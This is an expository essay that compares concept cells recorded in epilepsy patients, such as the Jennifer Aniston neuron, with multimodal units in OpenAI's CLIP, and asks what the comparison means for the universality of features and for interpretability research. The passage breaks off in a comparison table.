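# Concept cells in the human brain and the case for universal features in AI

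## The two discoveries and the argument that joins them

Concept cells are neurons in the human medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the brain that is central to memory. Each responds to one or a few persons, places or things across very different pictures. Under the strict definition, it must also respond to their names. Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported the best-known example in 2005, a neuron that fired when a patient saw photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and barely fired for other pictures. In 2021 researchers at OpenAI found similar units in CLIP, an artificial neural network that learns to match images with captions. Single units responded to photographs of a person, to drawings and to the written name.

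A brain and CLIP differ in material, size and how they learn. If both end up with such units, perhaps most systems that learn enough about the world do, and perhaps what one network learns also appears in the next. This matters in practice to people who work on interpretability, the attempt to find out what the internal parts of a network compute. Analyzing a model is slow and developers replace their models quickly, so the work stays useful only to the extent that the next model resembles the last.

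### Recording single neurons in people

Scientists seldom get to put electrodes into a living human brain, but epilepsy surgery gives them the chance. When drugs fail to control a patient's seizures, surgeons may implant electrodes for a week or two to find where the seizures start. During that time, the patient can look at pictures on a screen. Surgeons place the electrodes solely according to clinical need, often in the medial temporal lobe (MTL), which comprises the hippocampus, the amygdala, the entorhinal cortex and the parahippocampal cortex.

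Most of this research relies on Behnke-Fried electrodes. These add fine wires to the electrodes that doctors use anyway, as Kubska and Kamiński explain in *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* (2021). In *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain* (2024), the large clinical contacts sit on a hollow rod 1.25 millimetres across, which also holds a bundle of eight recording wires, each 40 micrometres thick, and a reference wire. The standard plan in *Concept and location neurons in the human brain* (2024) has five bundles in each hemisphere, or 80 recording wires per patient, and the wires extend about four millimetres beyond the rod.

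Each wire picks up the electrical pulses, or spikes, of whatever neurons lie near its tip. Spikes from different neurons have slightly different shapes, so researchers infer which spikes came from the same neuron by using software to sort them into clusters, which a person then checks. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization* (2026) lists typical criteria for calling a cluster a single unit, meaning one neuron: the spikes keep a consistent shape, and no two come closer together than the millisecond or so a neuron needs to recover. Messier clusters, which probably mix several neurons, count as multi-units.

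The sample is also tiny. In *Selectivity and invariance for visual object perception*, Ison and Quian Quiroga (2008) estimate that one session can capture up to 100 of the around one billion neurons in the MTL, or at most one in ten million. The patient sees perhaps a hundred pictures, so a neuron that fires for a single actress might well fire for something else that the patient wasn't shown.

The function of the MTL is known mainly from the effects of damage to it. In 1953 surgeons removed much of the MTL on both sides from a patient known as H.M. His intelligence remained normal, and he could still recognise people and objects and learn new motor skills, but he could no longer form lasting memories of facts and events. Ison and Quian Quiroga conclude that concept cells are very unlikely to be responsible for recognition. The MTL receives input from the inferotemporal cortex, the last purely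 visual stage in the brain, and its concept cells more plausibly help turn what a person has just seen into a memory.

### Units, features and superposition

An artificial network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, and usually passes the sums through a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts the weights. Each output number belongs to one unit (machine-learning papers mostly write "neuron"), and its value for a given input is the unit's activation. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) describes the activations of all *d* units in a layer as an activation vector, a point in a *d*-dimensional activation space. A researcher with access to the network can read every unit for every input, rather than only a sample.

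A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve, a dog's snout or the plural form of a word. Researchers usually assume that each feature has its own direction *w* in activation space, so that the activation vector *h* is roughly a sum:

*h* ≈ *x*₁*w*₁ + *x*₂*w*₂ + … + *x*ₙ*w*ₙ

where each *x* measures how strongly its feature is present. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call such a representation linear, and stress that assuming it is not trivial. On this view a unit is only a special direction, one that runs along an axis of the space.

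Sometimes a feature lies neatly along a unit. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, an essay on the image classifier InceptionV1, described units that respond to curves of one orientation. They also described a unit that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, with no shared visual property that could explain it. That unit is polysemantic. (Neuroscientists speak of mixed selectivity for a related phenomenon.)

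Units can become polysemantic through superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units. A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* mutually perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate superposition with three colours in a layer of two units. Red has the direction (1, 0), green (−1/2, √3/2) and blue (−1/2, −√3/2), so the three arrows are spread evenly around a circle. Pure red at full strength produces the vector (1, 0). Reading the colours back means projecting this vector onto each arrow, which gives 1 for red and −1/2 for both green and blue, and then applying ReLU, which sets the negative values to zero and leaves only red. When red and green are both at full strength, each interferes with the other, and the same procedure recovers both at half strength. When all three are at full strength,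 the arrows cancel to (0, 0) and no colour can be recovered. The scheme therefore works as long as few features are active at once.

Networks learn to do this in training. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. When the features were common, a network kept only the most important ones, one per dimension, and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, it represented more of them, with some interference between them. Olah and colleagues had already seen a hint of this in InceptionV1, where one layer has a clean car detector and the next spreads the car feature over units that mostly respond to dogs. Researchers now recover such features with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of directions.

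### The grandmother-cell dispute

Neuroscientists argued about how many neurons it takes to represent a thing long before anyone could record concept cells. In 1890 William James speculated about a "pontifical" cell to which our consciousness is attached. Charles Sherrington rejected the idea in 1940 in favour of "a million-fold democracy whose each unit is a cell". This history comes from *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* by Gross (2002), who also took part in the debate.

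The first detailed proposal came from the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski in 1967. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had shown that cells early in the visual system respond to simple features such as edges, and cells further along respond to more complex combinations. Konorski extrapolated that the top of the hierarchy should contain "gnostic" units for faces, hands, places and other whole objects of perception, grouped in their own patches of cortex. He also had evidence that lesions in particular areas can leave a person unable to recognise faces but with much else intact.

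The name that stuck, "grandmother cell", came from a joke Jerry Lettvin told students at MIT around 1969. In it, a neurosurgeon finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, "whether animate or stuffed, seen from before or behind", or in caricature. He removes them from Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of Philip Roth's novel, who afterwards remembers the blintzes he ate on Thursdays but has no idea who cooked them. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells. Textbooks later used the term for the notion that one neuron stands for one thing, which made it easy to criticize. But Lettvin's story has thousands of cells per mother, and Gross likewise allows for many grandmother cells with the same response.

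Horace Barlow took a position between James and Sherrington in *Single Units and Sensation* (1972). He proposed that perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level neurons, each representing something about as complex as the meaning of a word. He called them cardinal cells, after the church rank below pope, because there are many of them rather than one.

The rival to all of these is distributed coding, also called ensemble or population coding, in which no single cell stands for grandmother. One cell responds to wrinkles, another to white hair, and a third to several different old women, and only the pattern across the whole group identifies her. Monkey recordings gave this view good support. Gross and his colleagues had found cells in the inferotemporal cortex that fire selectively to faces, and Konorski saw them as confirmation of his gnostic units. But even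 the most selective of these cells usually fire, if more weakly, to a variety of faces.

Distributed codes can also represent far more items with the same number of neurons. If each neuron is simply on or off, 100 neurons can represent 100 items when each neuron stands for one item, but 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) when each pattern of activity stands for a different item. A one-cell-per-item code also seems to need separate cells for grandmother in profile and grandmother in a hat, and if only one cell represents her, that representation is lost when the cell dies. But Foldiak and Endres (2008) point out in *Sparse coding* that dense patterns have drawbacks too. A downstream neuron would need input from the whole population to identify an item, and two patterns active at once combine into a third.

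Sparse coding is a compromise in which a small fraction of the neurons, different for each item, is active at any time. Activating exactly five of 100 neurons gives about 75 million possible patterns. In *Sparse coding in the primate cortex*, Földiák rates such codes as high in capacity, fast to learn and tolerant of faults, with interference under control. Ison and Quian Quiroga add that invariance weakens the profile-and-hat objection, because a cell that responds regardless of viewpoint removes the need for separate cells for other viewpoints. They place concept cells within sparse coding, close to Barlow's cardinal cells.

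### Sparsity, selectivity and invariance

Descriptions of concept cells tend to conflate sparsity, selectivity and invariance. Sparsity is how small a fraction of the stimuli activates a unit, or how small a fraction of the units a stimulus activates. Selectivity is how exclusively a unit responds to one concept. Invariance is how little its response changes when the same concept appears in another view, medium, language or context. In an example from Ison and Quian Quiroga, a robot watching a film needs selectivity to tell Robert De Niro from Al Pacino, and invariance to recognize De Niro from one scene to the next.

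The two ways of measuring sparsity can give different results. Rolls and Treves (1990) called a representation sparse when few neurons respond to a stimulus, and a neuron finely tuned when it responds to few stimuli. Suppose 100 units all respond to the same one of 100 pictures. Each unit is as finely tuned as possible, yet that picture activates every unit. Foldiak and Endres use perfectly correlated units like these to show that fine tuning does not guarantee a sparse code.

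Here are four invented units and 20 invented stimuli. The cells give the number of stimuli in each group that activate the unit.

| Unit | Grandmother, photographed from the front (10) | Grandmother in profile, drawn, written, spoken (4) | A bridge: photograph, drawing, name (3) | A dog: photograph, drawing, name (3) | Share of all stimuli | What it has |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10% | sparsity only |
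| B | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | selectivity only |
| C | 10 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 85% | invariance only |
| D | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 15% | all three |

Only unit D behaves like a concept cell. Unit A responds to only two things, but they are unrelated, and it responds to each in only one form. Unit B responds only to grandmother, but stops when she turns her head. Unit C responds to both grandmother and the bridge in every form, but its response does not distinguish between them.

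Unit B fails on sparsity only because half the stimuli are front-view photographs of grandmother. If the set included one such photograph instead of ten, B would respond to one stimulus in 11 and pass for sparse. This is why Ison and Quian Quiroga warn against comparing sparsity figures between brain areas when the experimenters used different stimuli. The warning also applies to comparisons between a brain and a network.

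### Four meanings of "universal"

The claim that networks share their features got its name and its best-known early statement in 2020, when Olah and colleagues proposed universality as the third of three deliberately speculative claims about neural networks: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." (A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them.) They credited earlier work with the idea and called their own evidence anecdotal. They had found two low-level features, curve detectors and detectors for boundaries between coarse and fine texture, in several image classifiers of different design, including some trained on photographs of places instead of objects. They said better evidence would need to show more than correlated units, since a detector for fur and a detector for dog bodies will correlate strongly and still be different features.

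If the claim held in its strongest form, they wrote, researchers could compile a kind of periodic table of visual features. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to pick a few important models and hope those models stopped changing every year.

"Analogous" leaves a lot open. Two systems can be alike in at least four ways:

- Shared format: they use the same kind of code, such as sparse and selective units, whatever the units stand for.
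- Shared geometry: they place the same inputs at similar distances from one another, whatever their individual units do.
- Shared axes: individual units of one match individual units of the other.
- Shared features: the same meaningful directions exist in both, whether or not they lie along single units.

A two-unit example separates most of these. In network one, grandmother produces the activation vector (1, 0) and the bridge (0, 1). Network two is the same network with this layer rotated by 45 degrees, so that grandmother produces (0.7, 0.7) and the bridge (−0.7, 0.7). The two points lie 1.4 apart in both networks, so the geometry is the same. Both networks have a grandmother direction and a bridge direction, so the features are the same too. But no unit in one matches a unit in the other, and even the format differs, since network one has a unit for each thing while both units in network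 two react to both. (The units of network two are polysemantic without any superposition, as there are only two features for two units. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* is about this distinction.)

If the next layer of network two undoes the rotation, the networks behave identically on every input. Elhage and colleagues use this kind of argument to explain why, in some layers, it makes no sense to ask what a single unit means. Other layers have what they call a privileged basis: a function like ReLU acts on each unit separately, which makes the axes special and may encourage features to line up with them. We can reasonably expect matching units only in layers with a privileged basis, and even there features often don't line up with the axes.

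In practice, two networks can also share geometry without sharing every feature. If the distances match exactly, a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, maps one network's points onto the other's, and every direction has a counterpart. But real matches are approximate, and a feature that is active on one input in 100,000 barely affects an average over all distances. Two networks could therefore score as nearly identical when only one of them has that feature.

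### The argument, premise by premise

Olah and colleagues reasoned that if features recur across artificial networks, biological networks might have them too. The argument from concept cells is instead an inference from brains to artificial networks.

1. Human brains have sparse, selective and invariant units. This needs no likeness between brains and machines. It needs shared format from one person to the next, so that what holds for a few dozen neurons in a few patients holds for people in general.

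2. Artificial networks have units or features with the same properties. This again needs shared format, now between brain and network. A brain with a cell for one actress and a network with a unit for one make of car would satisfy it. The words "or features" widen the premise a good deal, because a feature need not lie along any unit, and a concept cell is by definition a single neuron.

3. A common cause explains the match. Here the argument can go two ways. The cause might be something about codes, such as the need to store many items without mixing them up. That would explain a shared format and leave open what the units stand for. Or it might be something about the world, which contains people, dogs and bridges for any learner to discover. That would explain shared features, but then the match between brain and network has to be one of content as well.

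4. The same cause acts on other architectures, that is, on networks with a different plan of layers and connections. The likeness in question is now between one network and another, and its kind depends on the cause. A pressure on codes predicts that other networks will share the format, while structure in the world predicts that they will share features and probably some geometry.

5. So interpretations should carry over between networks. An interpretation is a statement such as "this direction in this layer stands for bridges", and for it to hold elsewhere the other network must at least have that feature. If the statement is about a particular unit, the networks must share axes. Shared geometry would help a researcher to find the matching direction, by fitting a map from one activation space to the other. With nothing but a shared format, the researcher could reuse the method of looking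 for sparse directions, and would have to work out afresh what each one means.

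## The recordings that revealed concept cells

The claim that human brains have sparse, selective and invariant units goes back to recordings from eight epilepsy patients in Los Angeles, which Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) reported in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*. They made the recordings in 21 sessions of about half an hour each. The researchers already had this kind of neuron in mind from earlier recordings, in which one unit responded only to three completely different images of Bill Clinton, and other units responded only to the Beatles, *The Simpsons* or Michael Jordan.

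Such neurons are easy to miss because they are almost silent until the right picture appears. In the older experiments, researchers set the threshold for detecting spikes at the start of a session, when the most selective neurons weren't firing, so they usually missed them. The study's supplement, Quian Quiroga's *Invariance of Single Cells in Human MTL*, explains that the team avoided this by storing the continuous signal from each wire and sorting the spikes afterwards.

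### A search in two sessions

The day usually began with a screening session, in which the patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. The researchers had picked some of these after interviewing the patient. Each picture appeared six times, for one second each time, in a shuffled order. To keep the patient's attention, the researchers asked the patient to press a key after each picture to indicate whether it contained a human face.

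They then analyzed the data quickly, because recording conditions can change within a few hours, and held a testing session. The patient saw three to eight different views of everything that had evoked a response in the morning. If too few pictures had evoked a response, the researchers added the ones with the strongest responses. An average testing session had 89 pictures of 14 people or things, with clothing, size and viewpoint as varied as possible.

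To decide whether a unit responded to a picture, the researchers counted its spikes between 300 and 1,000 milliseconds after the picture appeared and took the median over the six showings. The median had to be at least two spikes and more than five standard deviations above the unit's average count before pictures. The two-spike minimum matters for very quiet units, where a single spike might otherwise be enough.

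Of 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture, each to only 2.8% of the pictures on average. Fifty-one of the 132 responded invariantly to different pictures of the same person or thing: 38 to a person, six to a landmark, five to an animal and two to a kind of food. Eight of the 51 responded this way to two different individuals, or to an individual and an object. About half of the 51 were in the hippocampus, and the rest were spread across other parts of the medial temporal lobe. Only eight of the 132 responsive units also responded to the written name of a person or thing, so under the strict definition the study found very few concept cells.

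### The Jennifer Aniston unit

The famous neuron was in the left hippocampus of a patient who saw 87 pictures, seven of which showed Jennifer Aniston alone. It fired for all seven, averaging almost five spikes between 300 and 600 milliseconds after a picture appeared. Before pictures appeared, it fired about once in 50 trials, and it fired almost as rarely for most of the other pictures.

Quian Quiroga and colleagues measured the unit's invariance by checking how well its spike counts separate the Aniston pictures from the rest. Suppose someone guesses "Aniston" whenever the count for a picture is above some threshold. The hit rate is the share of the seven Aniston pictures that this rule catches, and the false positive rate is the share of the other 80 pictures that it catches by mistake. Plotting the hit rate against the false positive rate as the threshold is lowered gives a receiver operating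 characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly picked Aniston picture has a higher count than a randomly picked other picture, with ties counting half. This unit's area was 1.00, where 1 means that the counts separate the Aniston pictures perfectly and 0.5 means that they do no better than chance.

A unit could also score high by chance, so the researchers drew 99 random sets of seven pictures and computed the area for each in the same way. They called a unit invariant only if the real set gave a larger area than all 99 random sets. A unit with no preference for the person would pass this test about 1 time in 100.

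A unit must respond to more than one picture to pass the test. If a unit fired for one of the seven Aniston pictures and no others, its area would be about 0.57. But a random set of seven has a 7 in 87 chance of including that same picture, so about eight of the 99 random sets would tie with the real one, and the unit would fail. At a 1% error rate, only a handful of the 132 responsive units would be expected to pass by chance, far fewer than the 51 that did.

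Still, not all the units that passed were as selective as the Aniston unit. Half of them had an area below about 0.94, and the lowest scored 0.76. A unit for the basketball player Kobe Bryant scored near the bottom and responded to other pictures as well. The researchers had recorded it from the same wire as the Aniston unit, and poor spike sorting would have made the two look like one unit that responded to both celebrities.

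The Aniston unit, which gave concept cells their popular name, responded to her in different poses and clothes, but not when she was pictured with the actor Brad Pitt, her husband at the time. In the same session, a cluster in the right hippocampus, probably of several neurons, responded to pictures of the couple but not to pictures of Aniston alone. In the ROC analysis, the researchers counted the pictures of the couple as "other" pictures. If they had counted them as pictures of Aniston, the unit would have missed some and its score would not have been perfect.

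### What eight patients can and cannot show

The share of invariant units, 51 in 132, is not an estimate of how common concept cells are, because the stimuli were chosen in a way that suits finding rare cells rather than counting them. The interviews had tilted the screening towards things the patient was likely to know, and the testing sessions then used mainly things that had already evoked a response in at least one unit.

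The 861 units that responded to none of the pictures are just as hard to interpret. A session covered about 14 people or things in several views, plus single pictures of others, while an adult knows thousands. Some of these units may have been concept cells for a cousin or a school, and others may have had a different function. Doctors chose the electrode sites for clinical reasons, so some of the recorded tissue may also have been diseased. Rey, Ison and colleagues (2014) note in *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* that usually only a few of the monitored sites are involved in the seizures. This makes it less likely that diseased tissue produced the results, though nobody has comparable recordings from healthy people.

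Quian Quiroga and colleagues denied that they had found grandmother cells, in the sense of single neurons that each stand for only one thing. They pointed out that some of their units responded to more than one individual or object, and that they had time to try only a small fraction of all possible pictures.

Their remaining reason is less obvious and, I think it fair to say, the best of them: they found these cells at all.

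If each neuron responded to exactly one of 10,000 things a patient knows, a screening session with 100 pictures would have a 1% chance of including the right one for any given neuron. Yet the researchers kept finding pictures that neurons responded to within half an hour, which suggests that each cell responds to many things. Later researchers turned this reasoning into numerical estimates.

### Too late for recognition

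The responses began about 300 milliseconds after a picture appeared, much later than those of neurons in the macaque inferotemporal cortex, which respond after about 100 milliseconds. Rey and colleagues report similarly early responses in the corresponding human areas. These areas connect directly to the MTL, so the length of the path doesn't explain the delay. Within the MTL, neurons that respond later tend to be more selective, and neurons in the parahippocampal cortex respond earliest and are the least selective.

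Rey, Quian Quiroga and colleagues infer that the brain spends the extra time turning what the patient sees into something more abstract that memory can use. On their account, the visual cortex recognizes Aniston, and the concept cells help the patient remember later that a picture of her appeared on a laptop in the hospital. The delay alone can't establish this, because a late signal could contribute to recognition, for example by bringing back a name. Their account relies more on H.M. and other patients with MTL damage, who could still recognize what they saw.

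Other findings fit the memory account. Rey and colleagues describe experiments in which the cells fired without any picture being shown, when patients imagined one or recalled a video clip they had seen. In *Concept and location neurons in the human brain*, patients learned where on a screen items belonged, and concept cells fired more on the trials that the patients later remembered. Closer attention might have increased the firing and improved the memory, so this correlation doesn't prove that the cells store anything. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reports that the neurons' reactivation during sleep reflects the contents of an experience but not the order of events.

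The cells also seem to respond to what a patient thinks a picture shows. One patient in the 2005 study believed that photographs of the Baha'i Temple showed the Sydney Opera House, which looks somewhat similar, and a cluster of neurons in the hippocampus responded to both buildings and to the words "Sydney Opera". Rey and colleagues cite experiments with very brief pictures, in which neurons fired only when the patient recognized the picture. However, Reber, Faber and colleagues (2017), in *Single-Neuron Correlates of Conscious Perception in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, found that neurons also fire for their preferred pictures when the patient doesn't consciously see them, though later, more weakly and with less precise timing.

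Rey and colleagues showed four patients the same pictures 25 to 35 times to test whether concept cells merely signal that there is something new to store. The responses weakened over roughly the first 15 showings and then levelled off, well short of disappearing. If the cells signalled only novelty, their responses should have faded away once the pictures became familiar, so some part of the response seems to represent the thing itself.

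### Other species

Other mammals also have a hippocampus and need to remember whom they met and where. The best-known cells in the rodent hippocampus are place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular spot. In 2005, Quian Quiroga and colleagues noticed that place cells, like concept cells, are almost silent at rest, highly selective, and unaffected by which sensory cues identify the spot. The two kinds of cell are similar in how they respond, but a place cell represents a location rather than a person or thing.

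Other animals also have cells for individuals. *Hippocampal coding of identity, sex, hierarchy, and affiliation* (2025) describes hippocampal neurons in bats that encoded the same fellow bat across contexts, more or less strongly depending on its sex, rank and social ties. Macaques have view-invariant cells one stage earlier, in the inferotemporal cortex. Two monkeys lived for weeks with ten plastic toys in their cages but weren't trained to tell them apart. Of 233 visual neurons that didn't prefer faces, 21 then responded to all four tested views of one or more toys. This invariance to viewpoint is a much weaker property than a common response to a photograph, a caricature and a name.

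The closest match to the human cells comes from marmosets, small monkeys that live in family groups. In *Cross-modal representation of identity in the primate hippocampus* (2023), Tyree, Metke and Miller showed four marmosets photographs of colony mates from several angles and played recordings of those colony mates' calls. Of 1,602 hippocampal neurons that qualified for the analysis, 148 were selective for one individual. Of these, 52 responded only to the face, 39 only to the voice and 57 to both.

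Tyree and colleagues used a looser criterion than the human studies. A marmoset neuron's firing rate had to exceed its baseline by two standard deviations instead of five, and the researchers took the highest rate in any half-second of a stimulus that lasted about three seconds, which gives random fluctuations more chances to pass. They explain that marmoset hippocampal neurons fire much more at rest, at about 6.5 spikes per second, which makes a threshold of five standard deviations impractically high. With that threshold, only 166 of the 2,358 recorded neurons would have qualified, and none would have been selective for both the face and the voice of an individual.

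The marmoset recordings also show that little may depend on the selective cells. Tyree and colleagues trained a decoder to identify individuals from the activity of the whole population. When they removed the identity-selective neurons, the decoder did about as well. More than two-thirds of all the neurons carried information about at least one individual, usually about several. The researchers caution that the marmoset and human cells may not be strictly analogous, and say that this depends on what the cells do in memory, which nobody has yet compared across species.

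Quian Quiroga and others have gone further and argued that the human code is special. *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* reports that the responses of human neurons barely depended on context, whereas those of many neurons in monkeys and rodents do. It proposes that a different principle underlies memory in the human MTL, perhaps because language supplies the hippocampus with the meaning of a stimulus rather than the stimulus itself. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't set out to compare species and that doing so would require running the same experiment in each.

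Until then, the claim of uniqueness is hard to assess. Under the strict definition it is almost true by default, because monkeys can't read names, and the nearest substitute is a familiar voice. The differences in firing rates and thresholds make even the looser comparison uncertain. The evidence does support the conclusion that several mammals have hippocampal neurons that respond to particular individuals. But the combination of near-silence, extreme selectivity and invariance across pictures and words has so far been documented only in people.

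### How a cell comes to respond to something

Learning must produce these responses, since no one is born with a neuron for Jennifer Aniston. In *Rapid Encoding of New Memories by Individual Neurons in the Human Brain*, Ison, Quian Quiroga and Fried (2015) observed part of this learning in 14 patients. After a screening session, they paired a person or animal with a landmark, choosing pairs in which a neuron responded to one but not the other. They then pasted a cutout of the person or animal in front of the landmark and had the patient learn which figure went with which landmark.

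One hippocampal neuron fired at 13.1 spikes per second for a member of the patient's family. It fired at 3.6 for the Eiffel Tower, no faster than at rest. The patient saw the relative in front of the tower once and learned to associate the two. After that, the neuron fired at 7.6 spikes per second for the tower alone. Its average response to the other landmarks fell slightly, so it had not simply become more excitable. In another patient, units that had responded to the White House began to respond to the volleyball player Kerri Walsh.

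Of 613 units, 51 responded to one of the pictures before learning, and 21 of these came to respond selectively to its partner, where chance would have produced two or three. Patients typically learned a pair within two trials, and the units' firing jumped at about the same time. Among the 562 units that had responded to nothing beforehand, only 12 gained a response to any picture, fewer than the 28 that chance could have produced. Ison and colleagues conclude that the brain links two things by getting neurons that already respond to one to respond to the other as well, not by recruiting new neurons for the pair.

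In 13 of the 21 units, the responses to the relative and to the Eiffel Tower had similar timing, which suggests that these neurons had come to respond to the tower directly. If the tower had just reminded the patient of the relative, and the neuron was still responding to the relative, the response to the tower should have come later, as it did in the other eight units. Each experiment lasted about half an hour, so it is unknown how many of the new responses persisted until the next day.

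These patients already knew most of the people and places, so the experiment shows how an existing response spreads, not how the first one arises. A 2026 conference abstract, *The Emergence of Concept Cells in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, comes closer to showing the latter. Over several days, epilepsy patients learned to sort cartoon monsters into two invented families based on many features. Before and after each training session, they classified monsters they hadn't seen before. The patients picked up the categories within the first few sessions. In the preliminary results, single neurons selective for a family also appeared early, while activity across the recorded neurons reflected the structure of the categories. If this holds up in a full report, it will show selective responses to something that no patient could have known before entering hospital.

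### From one person to the next

Learning shapes the responses, so they vary with a person's experience. Rey and colleagues summarize a 2009 study in which Viskontas and colleagues compared types of pictures. Pictures of the patient's family, the patient, and the experimenters were the most likely to evoke responses, followed by celebrities and then strangers. The responses to the experimenters suggest recent learning, since the patients had met them only days earlier. Rey and colleagues also describe a British patient with a neuron that responded to Prince William and Kate Middleton. It was recorded four weeks before their wedding, when the couple were constantly in the news.

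The evidence for similarity between people is strongest for the format in which their neurons represent concepts. Teams in Los Angeles, London and Bonn have all found sparse, selective and invariant units in the MTL, studying different patients with partly different equipment and criteria. All the patients had epilepsy, but nothing suggests that epilepsy would create neurons that respond to a specific concept, such as the Taj Mahal.

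People form concept cells for things they know, so how much two people's cells overlap depends on their experience. Both can have cells for Jennifer Aniston if both know who she is, but only the one who knows a particular neurologist in London will have cells for that neurologist. Studies probably overstate the overlap, because researchers mostly use pictures of celebrities and landmarks that most patients recognize.

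The recordings show no sign of axes shared between patients. The Aniston neuron lay next to one that responded to Kobe Bryant, and the Halle Berry neuron, in another patient, lay next to one that responded to Mother Teresa. Rey and colleagues conclude that neighbouring neurons typically respond to unrelated things, so a cell's location gives no clue to what it responds to. A researcher who has found the Aniston neuron in one patient therefore has no way to locate its counterpart in another, and no reason to think that one particular counterpart exists.

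We don't yet know whether people share geometry in this region, since finding out would take recordings of many neurons in different people shown the same pictures. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026) give a reason to expect only a partial match. In *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, they propose that the hippocampus stores sparse and arbitrary links, such as who was at which café, while the neocortex organizes general knowledge in ordered hierarchies. Most people would place a dog nearer to a wolf than to a bridge, and on this proposal that common order belongs to the neocortex. In the hippocampus, a patient's representation of a relative can be close to that of the Eiffel Tower because the patient once saw them in the same picture.

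## Artificial neurons that were likened to concept cells

The artificial units best known for resembling concept cells come from CLIP, which OpenAI released in January 2021. CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, and OpenAI trained them together on 400 million images and their captions. Each network turns its input into a vector. As Bu and Gandelsman (2025) explain in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, CLIP scores the fit between an image vector *a* and a text vector *b* by their cosine similarity:

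(*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The score is 1 when both vectors point the same way. Contrastive training raises an image's score with its own caption and lowers its score with the captions of other images. With four images and their four captions, for example, training raises four of the 16 scores and lowers the other 12.

Captions seldom describe only what is visible. A caption for a photograph of a politician usually gives the politician's name, so an image network that can't tell politicians apart will do poorly at matching many captions to images. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) suggest that abstract units arise naturally because the text network uses topics such as a person or a country, and the image network has to build visual counterparts.

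### Finding and testing the units

Goh and colleagues examined the last convolutional layer on the image side of four CLIP models, focusing on a mid-sized model with about 2,500 units in that layer. A convolutional unit applies the same weights at every position in the image, so it can detect its pattern anywhere. The layer ends in a ReLU, which gives it a privileged basis, and the researchers found single units easier to interpret than random directions. After this layer, a single step pools the units' outputs across positions to produce the final image vector.

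The researchers first examined each unit in three ways. They found which images in a large dataset activated it most. They turned English words into images and noted which activated it most. And they used feature visualization, in which a program adjusts the pixels of an image step by step to increase the unit's activation. If a unit responds to a face, a logo and a word, feature visualization tends to produce a jumble of all three, so they added a term that steers the result towards one theme at a time.

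Researchers checked 50 units and judged 38 interpretable and nine polysemantic with recognizable parts. They could make no sense of the other three.

The images that activate a unit most show only how it responds at its peak. For a few units, the researchers therefore divided the whole range of activations into equal steps and drew the same number of images from each. They had to run millions of images through the network to fill the highest steps. One person sorted the images into categories without seeing the activations. The plots show what share of the images at a given activation belong to a category, but not what share of the category the unit misses, because the missed images are mixed in with the huge number that have activations near zero.

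### Spider-Man and Donald Trump

The first of these units, identified from the images that activated it most, responds to photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes, to comics and drawings of the character, and to an image of the word "spider". For contrast, Goh and colleagues show a unit from InceptionV1, an older image classifier, that responds to photographs of faces but not noticeably to drawn faces or to text.

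The Spider-Man unit also responds to ordinary spiders, so its name may be too narrow.

The researchers studied a Donald Trump unit much more closely, using about 650 hand-labelled images. It responds to photographs, caricatures and effigies of him, and to political symbols such as "Make America Great Again" hats. Among images that activated it more than 30 standard deviations above zero, over 90% were related to Trump. The unit responds more weakly to people who worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. To compare people in similar settings, the researchers searched the web for photographs of each person giving a speech at a microphone. The unit's typical activation tended to be higher for people more closely associated with Trump.

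The Trump unit's weaker response to Pence seems to be useful to the network. CLIP has no separate units for most of the people it recognizes, and represents them with combinations of units, often for related people or topics. The combination for Pence includes the Trump unit. The researchers also found no unit for Jennifer Aniston, but they did find one for the television series *Friends* that responds to her. According to OpenAI's announcement, CLIP can often recognize that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, though the team found no unit for the city and no neat combination of units that represents it.

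The announcement describes the units as a clue that abstraction may be a mechanism common to natural and artificial vision. The paper is more cautious, warning that the term "concept neurons" might lead people to read too much into the units. It says that their many associations distinguish them from grandmother cells as neuroscientists usually understand them, and compares them to topics instead. That comparison seems right, since one unit responds to a president, hats associated with him and his vice president.

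### The Halle Berry cell beside the CLIP units

Goh and colleagues compared their Spider-Man unit with a hippocampal neuron from the 2005 recordings. That neuron responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, drawings of her, and her written name, but not to other names. It even responded when she was masked as Catwoman, a film role she had played. The two sets of pictures look very similar, but they come from very different experiments.

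| | Human Halle Berry cell | CLIP's Spider-Man and Trump units |
|---|---|---|
| Stimuli | Photographs, drawings and the written name, along with other people and things | Internet images, words turned into images, and images synthesized to activate the unit |
| Number of stimuli | About 90 in an average testing session, six showings each | Millions searched by program; about 650 labelled by hand for the Trump unit |
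| Definition of a response | A median of at least two spikes, and more than five standard deviations above the cell's count before pictures | No threshold; the activation is a number on a continuous scale |
| Test of invariance | ROC area compared with 99 random sets of pictures | Inspection of examples, and for the Trump unit blind labelling |
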